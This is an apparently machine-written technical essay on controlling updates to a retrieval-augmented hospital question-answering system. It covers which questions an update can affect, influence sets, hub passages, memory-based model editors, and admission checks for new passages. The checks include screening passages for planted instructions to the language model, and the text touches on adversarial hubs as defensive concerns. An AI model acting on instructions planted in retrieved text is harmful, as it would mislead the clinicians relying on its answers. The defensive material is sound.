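# Bounding Updates to the Knowledge Base of a Deployed Language Model

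## What a knowledge base is, and what it means to bound an update

A question-answering system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and passes the text it finds to a language model along with the user's question. The collection is the system's knowledge base. It is separate from the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so an operator can correct a document and have the system answer from the corrected version the same day, without retraining the model. *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that 60% of enterprise systems built around language models use some form of RAG.

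The same ease creates a control problem, because any change to the documents can alter answers that someone checked before the system went live. A full review repeats the complete evaluation and approval that the system passed before deployment, and it is seldom practical for the operator to do one each time a document changes. A bounded update is a change to the knowledge base that the operator releases without full review because it stays within limits set and checked beforehand. In regulated fields, those limits may be written into a predetermined change control plan, which a regulator approves in advance. Suitable limits depend on how the system gets from a document to an answer.

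### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages (called "chunks"), which can be anything from a sentence or two to a page. An embedding model, a neural network separate from the one that writes the answers, turns each passage into a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The vectors go into an index, a data structure for quickly finding the nearest neighbours of any given vector.

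The system also turns each question into a vector, and the retriever scores passages by how close their vectors are to it. A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. For example, with vectors of only two numbers, a question about a drug dose might have the vector (0.6, 0.8). A passage on dosing at (0.5, 0.8) then scores 0.30 + 0.64 = 0.94, a passage on side effects at (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.84, and one on visiting hours at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.62. If the system keeps the two best, so that k = 2, the top-k list holds the passages on dosing and side effects. Those two go into the prompt with the question, and the language model writes its answer from the prompt.

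Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and retrieved five or ten per question. They called what the model had learned in training its parametric memory and the index its non-parametric memory. One of their experiments shows how much the model's answers depend on the index. They built one index from Wikipedia in December 2016 and another from December 2018, and listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed in between. Then they asked the same model who held each office. When the index matched the year in question, the model got 70% right for 2016 and 68% for 2018. When the indexes were swapped, it got only 12% right for 2016 and 4% for 2018.

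Lewis and colleagues rightly presented this as an advantage, but it also means that a stale or wrong index can ruin most answers of a certain kind even when nobody has changed the model. Their generator had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. A current model holds far more knowledge in its weights, so the exact figures will not carry over.

Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, write the whole process as one formula. Without their symbols for settings it reads:

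answer = G(q, R(q, C))

Here q is the question, C the knowledge base, R the retriever and G the language model. R(q, C) is the top-k list for q. R has settings such as k, the passage length and the embedding model, and G has settings such as the model version and how much randomness it uses in choosing words. An update replaces C with a new state C′ or changes a setting of R, and leaves G unchanged. In a system that searches once per question, C can influence the answer only through R(q, C), so a passage outside the top-k list has no effect on that answer.

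Suppose a hospital has an assistant that answers questions from doctors and nurses. Its knowledge base holds 40,000 passages from clinical guidelines, and the assistant retrieves ten of them for each question. Every month the staff add or change 2,000 passages, or 5% of the total. A knowledge base of this size is ordinary. The guideline collection in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* had 627 documents and 10.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), enough for 40,000 passages of about 260 tokens each. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, two German guidelines, on stroke and on narrowed neck arteries, came to 770 passages. At that rate, 40,000 passages would come from about a hundred guidelines.

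### Kinds of update

| Update | What changes | In the hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | New passages join C | A new sepsis guideline |
| Edit | The text of existing passages | A lower maximum dose |
| Deletion | Passages leave C | A withdrawn protocol |
| Re-splitting | Where one passage ends and the next begins | Longer passages, same text |
| New embedding model | The vector of every passage | The supplier retires the old model |
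| Changed access rights | Which passages a given user's search can return | Ward nurses gain the pharmacy protocols |

Xu and colleagues describe a routine for additions, edits and deletions: bring the data in, verify it, store it under a version number, then split, embed and index only what is new or modified. They also advise storing access permissions with each entry so that the search returns only what the user is allowed to see. Changing permissions leaves the text the same but changes C for some users, and so possibly their answers.

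Re-splitting the text or switching to a new embedding model adds no facts, but it can still change how accurate the answers are. In *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*, Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues (2025) tested re-splitting at the Mayo Clinic. They put 30 common questions about recovery from nose surgery to four systems with the same reference text and model, varying only the method of splitting. Two doctors graded the answers. Accuracy was 50% with passages of roughly fixed length and 87% with passages that followed the topic. The 37-point gap suggests that re-splitting is more than maintenance, though the sample was small, the model (Gemini 1.0 Pro) was already old, and the better method also added a short machine-written heading to each passage, which may account for some of the gain.

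Kim and colleagues found smaller effects on more questions. They started with 300 questions from each of five datasets, all of which their system answered correctly with retrieval and wrongly without it. When they shifted the passage boundaries by half a passage, between 7.3% and 11.0% of answers no longer agreed with the original when they should have. When they swapped the embedding model for a larger one from the same supplier, the figure was 0% on one dataset and 13.6% on another. The system retrieved only one passage per question, which probably makes it more brittle than one that retrieves ten. Because the effect of the swap varied between datasets, a swap that did no harm on other data may still do harm on an operator's own.

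A new embedding model also requires the most work, because old and new vectors are not comparable. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, describe the standard procedure as re-encoding every passage, building a second index, validating it, switching traffic over and retiring the old one. They tested several ways of reusing the old index and found that these only postpone the re-encoding. In a typical case the upgrade raised the share of relevant passages among the top ten from 0.8335 to 0.8805. This average can rise only if some top-ten lists change, which also changes the prompts. Re-encoding 40,000 passages takes little computing, but all their vectors change at once, so the upgrade could affect any question.

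The formula also fits stores that are not document collections. Xu and colleagues list knowledge graphs (networks of facts linked by named relations), databases, live web search and human experts whom the system can ask. With live search, the operator does not control C, which changes without any update to approve. The checks that suit stored documents would also take too long while a user waits. Xu and colleagues instead filter the results as they arrive. An AI agent's memory, meaning the notes it keeps from its past work, also fits the formula.

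### What full review would involve

A full review of an AI system takes too much work to repeat for every small change to its knowledge base, such as a revised dosing table. Stanford Health Care, for example, requires a review called FURM ("fair, useful and reliable models") for every AI system proposed for use there. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes its three stages. In the "what and why" stage, staff define the problem, simulate the workflow to estimate how useful the system would be, project its finances and examine its ethics. The "how" stage covers testing on the hospital's own data and fitting the system into the local infrastructure. In the "impact" stage, staff plan how to monitor and evaluate the system once it runs. Clinicians, data scientists, IT staff, financial analysts, ethicists and administrators each lead parts of the work. The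 ethical part alone requires stakeholder interviews and a written report with recommendations, according to *Our Process* by HEAL-AI, the Stanford laboratory that does it. Of the six systems that Callahan and colleagues had assessed, two had moved on to planning and implementation.

The purely technical part takes less effort, but it adds up. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. One run of its main test, which has 519 questions, takes about three hours. The paper's records cover 574 runs over 52 days, or about 33 hours of testing per day, which is possible only with parallel runs. The team settled on a fixed subset of questions spread across the range of difficulty. With 100 questions, such a subset estimated the full pass rate to within 2.65 percentage points on average. This is a good tradeoff for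 tracking a score, but a pass rate does not show the operator which answers have changed.

Much evaluation also needs people. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners, found that 74% of the deployed agents depended primarily on human evaluation. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), an interview study of teams that build products on language models, twelve participants described starting with informal "vibe checks", and practitioners often found standard automated metrics "bordering on useless". Even one full round of testing can need more people than are available. *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI* describes a search tool loaded with 711 documents from the US drug regulator, but limited money and time meant that it was tested on only 112 of them.

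Xu and colleagues expect data to change far more often than the software around it, perhaps continuously. They call for a new round of offline testing when the pipeline changes or the make-up of the data shifts, such as when a new source or another language is added. A revised guideline from a familiar source would not normally trigger that testing.

### Why reading the passages is not enough

The obvious cheap substitute is to have a clinician read everything that changes. At two minutes a passage, the hospital's 2,000 monthly passages would take about 67 hours, or most of two working weeks. A hospital might pay for that, but the clinician would judge each passage by itself, whereas the model receives it with nine others, retrieved for a question the clinician has not seen.

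*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026) shows the difference with an experiment that kept the model, prompt and retrieval settings the same while the searchable part of a web collection grew from one portion to seven. On a question about a ship, the system answered "The Devastator" twice with the small collection and "The Executor" twice with the large one, which is a plausible answer but a different ship. Adding pages also corrected some answers. When asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, the system answered "UNKNOWN" with the small collection and correctly named Polly Walker with the large one. Someone who read the added pages carefully would have been unlikely to predict either change, and the pages may have had nothing wrong with them.

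### Three things an operator can bound

An operator can limit what enters the knowledge base, which questions a change affects, and how much that change can alter an answer.

Limits on entry apply to the passage itself. The hospital might accept only text that its guideline committee has signed and dated, and reject anything that contradicts a passage already in force. This check uses neither the retriever nor the language model, so it does not determine what the system will say after the passage is added.

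An update's reach is the set of questions whose top-k list it changes, that is, every q for which R(q, C′) differs from R(q, C). If the two lists are identical, the prompt is too, so any difference between the answers comes from the model's randomness. An operator can compute reach for any list of known questions without calling the language model, by running the retriever once on C and once on C′, and then focus the tests that do call the model on the questions whose lists changed.

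The remaining limit is on the distance between the old answer, G(q, R(q, C)), and the new one, G(q, R(q, C′)). A mathematical proof can sometimes bound this distance. More often, the operator has to measure it by running the model on q several times before the update and several times after, because answers vary from run to run.

None of these can replace the others. A general paragraph on hand hygiene might appear in hundreds of top-ten lists without changing any answers. A dosing passage with a misplaced decimal point can come from the right committee and affect only one question, yet make the answer to that question dangerous. The operator also doesn't always want answers to change only slightly. If the committee halves a maximum dose, the answers about that dose should change to match the new limit.

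All of this assumes that G stays fixed. Changing the model's weights is different because every question passes through them, and there is no top-k list to compare before and after. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) lists editing methods that write new facts into the weights (MEND, ROME and MEMIT) and others that keep the edits in added modules (SERAC, GRACE and WISE). The second group is closer to a knowledge base. According to the survey of earlier work in *MeMo* (2026), training a model on new knowledge often damages its earlier knowledge, skills and safety training. The survey also reports that irrelevant or misleading passages substantially degrade the answers of retrieval systems. Fixed weights therefore do not guarantee stable behaviour, but they do confine the change to text that the operator can list, search and remove. Most operators already work with fixed weights; in *Measuring Agents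 in Production*, 70% of the agents ran on off-the-shelf models with no weight tuning. They still have to watch for a supplier replacing the model behind the service. For the hospital assistant, that would be a change to G, which limits on the knowledge base do not cover.

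## Which questions an update can affect

The hospital changes 2,000 passages a month and cannot retest every question its staff might ask, so it needs to know which questions a given update can affect. For a simple retriever, it can work this out exactly from only a few scores per question.

Let s(q, d) be the score of passage d for question q, and let the cut-off t(q) be the score of the k-th best passage already in the knowledge base. An added passage d changes the list only if s(q, d) is above t(q). For example, if k is 10 and the tenth passage for a question about sepsis scores 0.71, a new passage at 0.74 enters the list and pushes the tenth one out, while a new passage at 0.68 changes nothing. A deletion changes the list only if the deleted passage was on it, and the next-best passage then moves up. An edit is a deletion plus an addition. If the old version was on the list, the prompt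 changes even when the new version takes the same place, because the wording differs.

Now take a whole update that removes the passages in a set D and adds those in a set A, with each edit counted in both. Its reach is:

reach = { q : some d in D is in R(q, C), or some a in A has s(q, a) > t(q) }

If neither condition holds for a question, all ten old passages remain and no new passage outranks any of them, so the list stays the same. If either holds, at least one old passage leaves the list. The hospital therefore doesn't have to work out how its 2,000 changes interact. It only needs a fixed rule for ties, such as preferring the older passage.

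### Influence sets

Database researchers studied this problem long before language models used search indexes. *Influence Sets Based on Reverse Nearest Neighbor Queries* (Korn and Muthukrishnan, 2000) describes a hypothetical service that gives each customer the five closest parcel drop-off points and notifies the customer when that list changes. The influence set of a new drop-off point is the set of customers whose lists change when it opens. If questions are the customers and passages are the drop-off points, the reach of a new passage is its influence set, meaning the questions whose lists of closest passages change when it is added.

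An ordinary search starts from a customer and finds the nearest points. Finding the influence set requires the reverse search, which starts from a new point and finds the customers who would have it among their k nearest. Korn and Muthukrishnan's method draws a circle around each customer that passes through the customer's k-th nearest point. A new point affects exactly those customers whose circles it falls inside, and their circles then shrink. When a point is removed, the circles of the customers who had it among their k nearest grow to reach the next nearest point. The radius of each circle corresponds to t(q).

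Retesting every question within a fixed distance of the new passage is simpler than using the circles, but it can include many unaffected questions or miss many affected ones. Korn and Muthukrishnan tested this method on a map with 100,000 American towns as customers and 400 others as service points, choosing the best possible radius for each new site. When the radius was wide enough to include every affected town, only 44.3% of the towns inside it were affected. When it was narrow enough to exclude every unaffected town, it included only 40.2% of the affected ones.

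The shortcut of using one threshold for every question fails because cut-offs vary. The hospital may have dozens of passages on sepsis but only a few on a rare antidote, so a sepsis question might have a cut-off of 0.82 and an antidote question a cut-off of 0.55. If the hospital retested every question that scored above 0.70 with a new passage, it would retest the sepsis question at a score of 0.75, which is below that question's cut-off, and miss the antidote question at 0.60, which is above its cut-off.

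There is also no limit on how many questions one passage can affect. Korn and Muthukrishnan note that a point on a flat map can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others when all the points are of one kind, but that this limit disappears when customers and service points are separate sets.

Cheema, Lin and colleagues (2010) went from listing the affected customers to drawing the "influence zone", the area in which any current or future customer would have the new point among their k nearest. A hospital would like such a zone for questions that nobody has asked yet. But the work was aimed at maps, and Korn and Muthukrishnan had already warned that very high dimensions might need other methods. When vectors contain several hundred numbers, operators have to work from a sample of questions.

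### When an unchanged list is enough

An update doesn't change the distribution of possible answers to questions outside its reach, because the prompt and the model stay the same. This is a reason not to retest those questions, but it doesn't guarantee that each one will get the same answer as before. When Ning sent identical prompts twice, the two answers disagreed in meaning about 11% of the time.

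The argument also holds only if the prompt stays identical. If the prompt template includes the date of the last update, every prompt changes every month. The reach formula also assumes a simple retriever that scores each passage separately, compares all of them, and runs once per question. Many deployed systems differ in at least one of these ways.

**Approximate search.** A search of a large index compares the question with only some of the vectors. In a common design called HNSW, each vector is linked to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the question. According to *SHINE* (2025), deletions followed by insertions can leave some vectors unreachable, and operators commonly rebuild the index after a certain number of deletions. A passage whose vector is unreachable drops out of every list it was on, even though nobody deleted it and no other passage outscored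 it. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) proposes different update rules and a backup index whose results are merged with the main index's. The hospital can avoid the problem by comparing each question with every passage. With 40,000 passages and vectors of, say, 768 numbers, this takes about 31 million multiplications per question, which a modern computer does in well under a tenth of a second.

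**Scores based on word frequency.** Keyword search gives more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection. In the simplest version, a word's weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose 200 of the hospital's 40,000 passages mention sepsis and 250 mention lactate. The weights are 5.30 and 5.08, so for the query "sepsis lactate" a passage containing only "sepsis" ranks above one containing only "lactate". The hospital then adds 2,000 passages, of which 200 mention sepsis and none mention lactate. The weights become 4.65 and 5.12, which reverses the order of the two old passages even if no new passage enters the list. The operator can hold the word counts fixed between updates and treat each refresh of the counts as a separate update that might affect any question.

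**Rerankers.** Many systems fetch, say, 50 candidate passages and have a reranker, a second and slower model, pick the best ten. A new passage might come 49th among the candidates and push out the passage that was 50th. If the reranker had put that old passage third, it disappears from the prompt, and the new passage may not appear there either. The safe course is to compute reach on the 50 candidates. This flags some questions whose final ten stay the same, but it doesn't miss any whose final ten change.

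**Query rewriting.** Some systems have a language model rewrite the user's question before the search, for example to replace "it" with what it refers to. The retriever then searches with the rewritten question instead of the original, and the rewriting can vary from run to run. The log therefore has to keep the rewritten text, and a question counts as affected if the update affects any of its likely rewritings.

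**Agents that search repeatedly.** An agent picks its second search after reading the results of the first, so a single changed list can alter which searches it runs next. If an update affects 1% of searches and a task takes eight, about 8% of tasks meet at least one changed list, assuming that the searches are independent. Even if every search in a logged task returns unchanged results, the operator learns only about the searches that the agent happened to run that day. Ning's experiments covered systems that search once. He notes that a changed result could either spread through an agent's later steps or get corrected along the way, and he regards measuring this as an open problem. Being "outside the reach" of an update is therefore a much weaker reason to skip a test for agents.

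### Replaying logged questions

An operator can estimate reach by making the before-and-after comparison on questions that people have asked. The hospital's assistant uses exact search and no reranker, so if the staff store the top-ten list and cut-off for each of 3,000 logged questions, they only need to score the 2,000 new passages against each question. Computing these 6 million scores takes seconds. The staff then check whether any deleted or edited passage was on a stored list.

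If the production retriever uses approximate search or word-frequency scores, the stored cut-offs are not enough, and the operator has to run the retriever in full on both snapshots. The operator should also run it twice on the same snapshot to check that the lists don't vary between runs. Ning did this for 1,800 combinations of question and collection size, and every list was identical, including the text. If the operator's lists do vary, it can't attribute every difference between the snapshots to the update.

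The replay produces a list of affected questions to test and the share of questions affected. If 60 of the 3,000 questions are affected, the share is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5% to 2.6%. How much each list changes is a separate measurement.

If no question in a random sample of n is affected, the true share of affected questions, p, could still be above zero. The chance of drawing such a sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 questions the limit is 0.1%, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. If the hospital's staff ask 20,000 questions a month, up to 20 of them could still be affected.

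That limit holds only if future questions resemble past ones, and an update can change what people ask. Once the hospital adds a guideline for a new drug, people start asking about the drug, and the old logs don't contain those questions. The staff can write and test questions based on the new passages, but they can't count these towards the 3,000 because they aren't a random sample of what users ask. Three thousand consecutive log entries from one busy week may also include long runs of near-identical questions from the same ward, so they provide less information than 3,000 independent questions.

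The upper limit can be much weaker for the group that matters most than for all questions together. If only 150 of the 3,000 questions concern children and none of those is affected, the upper limit on the share of questions about children that are affected is 2%, twenty times the overall limit. A hospital that worries mainly about children's doses should draw a separate, larger sample of those questions.

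### Passages that turn up everywhere

A replay also shows how many lists each passage appears on. With 3,000 questions and ten places per list, there are 30,000 places for 40,000 passages, so a passage appears on 0.75 lists on average. A passage that appeared on 300 lists would have 400 times the average. Researchers call such a passage a hub, and they use "hubness" for an index's tendency to produce hubs.

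Hubs arise partly because some vectors lie near the centre of the data, which makes them fairly close to everything, including unrelated questions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found that retrieval counts become more unequal as the number of dimensions increases, with a few hubs appearing in the results of many unrelated queries.

The choice of embedding method also matters. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 questions against 100,000 passages and kept the top ten passages for each question. With one method of condensing a passage into a single vector, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in a top ten. At least 30% would have been left out even if the retriever had spread its results evenly, because there were only 69,800 places to fill. But about 2,550 passages filled all of those places, an average of 27 each. This was the worst result in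 the comparison, and a better embedding method would leave out fewer passages.

Adding one hub can therefore affect more questions than adding a hundred ordinary passages. Deleting a hub affects just as many, because another passage replaces it on every list it was on. Before release, the hospital could run each new passage through the replay and have someone review any that enters more than, say, 1% of the lists. The count must use the same search method as the deployed system. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) notes that a text written to score well on similarity of meaning may not stand out in keyword search, and vice versa.

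### Narrowing the reach in advance

Once someone has drafted an update, replay measures which questions it affects. An operator can also build the system so that some updates can't affect certain questions, whatever those updates score.

The crudest way to limit which questions an update can affect is to split the knowledge base into separate indexes. If the hospital keeps its paediatric guidelines in one index and searches it only when the user picks "paediatrics" from a menu, no change to those guidelines can affect a question about adults. The guarantee weakens if software chooses the index. A classifier that reads only the question will sometimes choose wrongly, but updates don't change its choices. One that compares the question with the contents of each index can change its choice when the contents change, so an update to the paediatric guidelines can again affect questions about adults.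 Splitting also works poorly for questions that need both indexes, such as one about a 17-year-old who is moving to adult care.

Metadata filters also limit which questions an update can affect, using labels on the passages such as department, country or date. The order of filtering and searching matters. Suppose the system retrieves the ten highest-scoring passages, and the tenth for a ward nurse's question scores 0.71. A new pharmacy protocol, which she is not allowed to read, scores 0.74. If the system filters first, the protocol is excluded from the search and her list stays the same. If it searches first, the protocol replaces the tenth passage and is then filtered out, leaving her with nine, so a document she may not read can change her answer. Filtering first prevents this if the labels are correct. Changing a label is also an update, because it adds the passage to some searches and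 removes it from others.

Access rights are filters that depend on who is asking, so an update's reach becomes a set of question-user pairs. If the hospital opens the pharmacy protocols to ward nurses, that update can affect any question a nurse asks, but no question from a doctor who already had access. Replaying the logged questions under an administrator's account would show no change, because the administrator already had access too, so each question needs to run with the rights of the person who asked it.

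A cap on passages per source limits how much of a prompt one source can supply. If no guideline may fill more than two of the ten places, a bad guideline can supply at most a fifth of the passages in any prompt. The cap also changes the cut-off for a guideline that already holds two places, since a new passage from it has to rank above the weaker of those two rather than the tenth passage on the list. Some defences against planted text choose an answer by a vote across passages, and they need a limit of this kind to keep one source from supplying most of the votes. But a cap does nothing about a single hub, and when only one guideline covers a topic, the system has to fill the other eight places with less relevant text.

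### SERAC and GRACE

In 2022, two research groups set out to correct a model's mistakes one at a time without changing its weights. They stored each correction outside the weights, so the system had to decide, for every question, whether a stored correction applied.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, called their system SERAC. It works as follows:

1. The operator stores a correction as text, for example "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson".
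2. When a question arrives, a small neural network called the scope classifier estimates, for each stored correction, the probability that it applies.
3. If the highest probability is below 0.5, the original model answers as if there were no corrections.
4. Otherwise a second small model answers, using the question and that one correction.

A correction's scope is the set of questions whose true answer it changes, including rephrasings and simple consequences such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" On a question-answering test, the classifier recognised 98.5% of easy questions within the scope but only 85.5% of hard ones. On a fact-checking test, it correctly rejected 99.3% of unrelated claims but only 70.6% of those that closely resembled the correction. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that numbers may cause some of these errors, since claims of 105,000 and 111,000 deaths may have nearly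 identical vectors. The same weakness would matter a great deal for corrections about drug doses.

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) uses a distance instead of a classifier to determine which questions a correction affects. Each layer of a model produces vectors as it processes a question. GRACE uses one of these as the *key* for a correction, gives the key a radius, and learns a *value*, a replacement vector that makes the model give the right answer. When a later question produces a vector inside that radius, GRACE substitutes the value. If the vector is outside every radius, the model runs unchanged.

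Only the starting size of a radius in GRACE is fixed. If a new correction is close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE enlarges the old radius to cover it. If the answers differ, GRACE sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. For example, if the starting radius is 3 and a conflicting correction is added at a distance of 4, both radii become 2. The first correction then no longer covers a question 2.5 away from its key, although it did before. A new correction can therefore undo part of an old one, much as a new passage can push an old one off the list of retrieved passages.

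A larger starting radius reduces the number of keys needed but can lower accuracy on questions the model was originally tested on. Microsoft Research (2023) describes a test with 3,000 corrections in a row. With a radius of 0.1, accuracy on the original test questions held at 0.72, but three of the four layers tested needed about 2,000 keys each. With a radius of 3.0, those layers needed only 800 to 1,000 because each key covered more rephrasings, but accuracy on the original questions fell below 0.70 at the worst layer. Hartvigsen and colleagues also acknowledge that, whatever the radius, correcting the model's answer about the latest pandemic from swine flu to COVID does not update its answer about the second-to-last one.

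Later tests were harsh on both systems. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, compared them with their own method, PENME, on 2,000 corrections from a dataset called CounterFact and 1,000 from another called zsRE. These are some of the results:

| Method | Model and dataset | Irrelevant prompts left unchanged | Rephrasings covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Llama-2-7b, CounterFact | 99.7% | 0.2% |
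| GRACE | T5-small, zsRE | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| SERAC | Llama-2-7b, CounterFact | 37.2% | 65.1% |
| PENME | Llama-2-7b, CounterFact | 86.9% | 90.6% |

On CounterFact, GRACE left almost all answers unchanged, including nearly all those it should have corrected. SERAC covered more rephrasings but also affected most of the irrelevant prompts. Rizwan and colleagues attribute these errors to shared wording. For example, a model can place "The twin city of Portsmouth is" closer to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" than it places "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". In T5-small, an irrelevant prompt with similar wording was closer to the correction than a true rephrasing in 46% of cases. In those cases, any radius that covers the rephrasing also covers the irrelevant prompt. PENME retrains the distances to separate the two. Its developers ran the comparison, so its lead deserves some caution. GRACE's results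 ranged from 0.2% to 99.3%, so a good result on one model or dataset is weak evidence about another.

*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar result for GRACE, which scored zero on 147 corrections because its keys rarely matched a rephrasing. Singh also argues that the standard tests can't measure the scope decision at all. He tried every option on each of 1,689 test questions, including ignoring the stored corrections. Ignoring them was never the only right choice, because every question asked for a corrected fact. A system that always applied a correction therefore did as well as a perfect judge of scope. When Singh withheld the relevant correction for half of the questions, a perfect judge gained 4.2 percentage points. His claim is too broad, since Rizwan and colleagues did use irrelevant prompts from CounterFact. But his warning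 also applies to the hospital. If the staff test a new dosing guideline only with questions about that drug, they can't find out whether it also changes answers about other drugs.

More recent editors face the same choice. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) tried larger radii over 200 corrections. Every test input already triggered a correction, so the larger radii reached no new inputs and only merged different corrections into too few slots. The editor in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) retrieves a candidate from its stored corrections, then uses a separate check to decide whether to apply it.

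An ordinary top-ten search has no such step, so it returns ten passages even when none is relevant. An operator can add a minimum score, in which case a new passage has to beat both the minimum and the cut-off to enter a list. But a minimum works well only if the scores separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones. When Singh raised the required confidence in his system from 0.85 to 0.97, no decisions changed, because the wrong matches already scored above 0.97. The gap between the best match and the runners-up was much more informative than the score itself.

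## Checking changes before they enter

The hospital can work out exactly which questions a new passage affects without knowing whether the passage is right. Admission checks, the tests that a passage must pass before it enters the knowledge base, deal with the passage itself. The hospital could ask seven questions about each of its 2,000 monthly passages, in this order:

1. Does it come from a permitted source?
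2. Is it authentic and unaltered?
3. Is it current?
4. Does it have the right format and subject?
5. Does it contradict anything already stored?
6. Does it contain instructions to the language model?
7. Who, if anyone, has to read it?

Checks of source, authenticity, date and format take little effort and are mostly mechanical, so they should come first. Looking for contradictions or planted instructions usually requires a language model, and human reading takes the most effort.

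### Source, authenticity, date and format

The hospital might accept text only from its guideline committee, its pharmacy and the national medicines regulator. This would block most accidental additions, such as a draft that someone uploads from a shared drive, but it wouldn't catch the committee's own mistakes.

Software uses hashes and signatures to check that a document is authentic. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different code. The publisher signs a document by combining its hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends signing the original data and having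 each person who revises it sign the revision. It also recommends a log of changes that people can add to but not rewrite.

A valid signature shows where a document came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the document is true. The signature is still valid if the committee types 50 mg instead of 5 mg before signing, or if a thief signs with a stolen key. The NSA guidance likewise says that content credentials, a kind of signed record of a file's origin and edits, can't show whether the content is "true".

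The publisher also signs a whole file, but the assistant stores passages that software has extracted from it. If the extraction drops a decimal point, 2.5 mg becomes 25 mg in a passage from a correctly signed document. The hospital can extract the text with two different programs, compare the numbers, and store a hash of each passage once the numbers match.

To check that a guideline is current, the software can reject it if it is past its expiry date and look for other versions of the same document. These checks show that the publisher still considers the text to be in force, but a guideline can be in force until 2028 even though the regulator issued a warning last week about a drug it covers. If a new version is added and the old one is kept, the assistant may retrieve both, so the same update should remove the old passages.

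Format checks cover language, length, units, labels and near-copies. A missing label can defeat the filters and access rights that limit an update's reach, and five copies of one paragraph could fill half of the top ten search results. The NSA guidance notes that a change in incoming data, such as a switch from miles to kilometres, can degrade a system. It would be worse if a supplier switched from milligrams to micrograms without relabelling its tables. Format checks can catch a missing unit, but not a wrong dose in the correct format.

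Most of the guidance concerns training data, and not all of it applies to a knowledge base. For example, the agencies suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the bad examples, but only for training. In a knowledge base, adding good passages on other subjects doesn't keep a bad one out of the top ten retrieved for a query.

### Contradictions

Comparing each of 2,000 new passages with all 40,000 stored ones would take 80 million comparisons. The software therefore retrieves, say, the 20 stored passages most similar to each new one and asks a language model whether any of them conflict with it. This reduces the number of comparisons to 40,000, but the check misses any conflicting passage that the search doesn't return.

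Comparing passages in pairs also misses conflicts among three passages. Suppose one passage recommends drug A for a condition, another recommends drug B for it, and a third forbids combining them. No two of these conflict, but a doctor can't follow all three. Twenty passages make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so checking every group soon takes a lot of computation.

*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) tested language models on 1,867 sets of documents, about 62% of which contained a planted contradiction. The best performer was Claude 3 Sonnet with an instruction to think step by step. Of the sets it flagged, 95% contained a contradiction (its precision), but it flagged only 57% of the sets that contained one (its recall). Without the instruction, its recall was 30%. Contradictions within a single document were the hardest for the models, none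 of which found more than 46% of them. Two human annotators marked 84 of 100 contradictions that involved one or two documents, but only 17 of 40 that involved three.

Those models date from 2024, and newer ones should do better. But precision in a hospital would be lower than 95% even with the same model, because real contradictions are much rarer than planted ones. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, ran their own checker on 700 randomly chosen facts from Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of those (3.3% of the 700) were real contradictions. The true rate is probably higher, since the checker will have missed some.

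Suppose 66 of the hospital's 2,000 new passages (3.3%) contradict something stored. The results from Gokul and colleagues imply that Claude 3 Sonnet wrongly flagged about 4.9% of the clean sets. At those rates, it would find 37 of the 66 contradictions and raise 94 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 95% to 28%.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) reports similar figures for real documents. Language models flagged 120 contradictions in ten privacy policies, of which 18 were real. The best combination of model and prompt had a precision of 26.3%. Older specialised tools flagged five contradictions, none of which were real.

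Other results from 2026 vary widely:

- The detector in *ConflictRAG* (2026) had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 85.6% on planted contradictions. Its F1 score, which combines the two, fell from 88.7% to 83.4% on questions that were ambiguous to begin with.
- Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, asked 14 open models to pull out every conflicting pair of statements from two full texts. The best F1 score was 48.58%. Even small models did much better when the researchers supplied the sentence pairs, so the main difficulty is finding the two statements that belong together.
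- In *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (2026), an agent noticed that an old security finding conflicted with the current state of the systems in 97% of 30 tasks.

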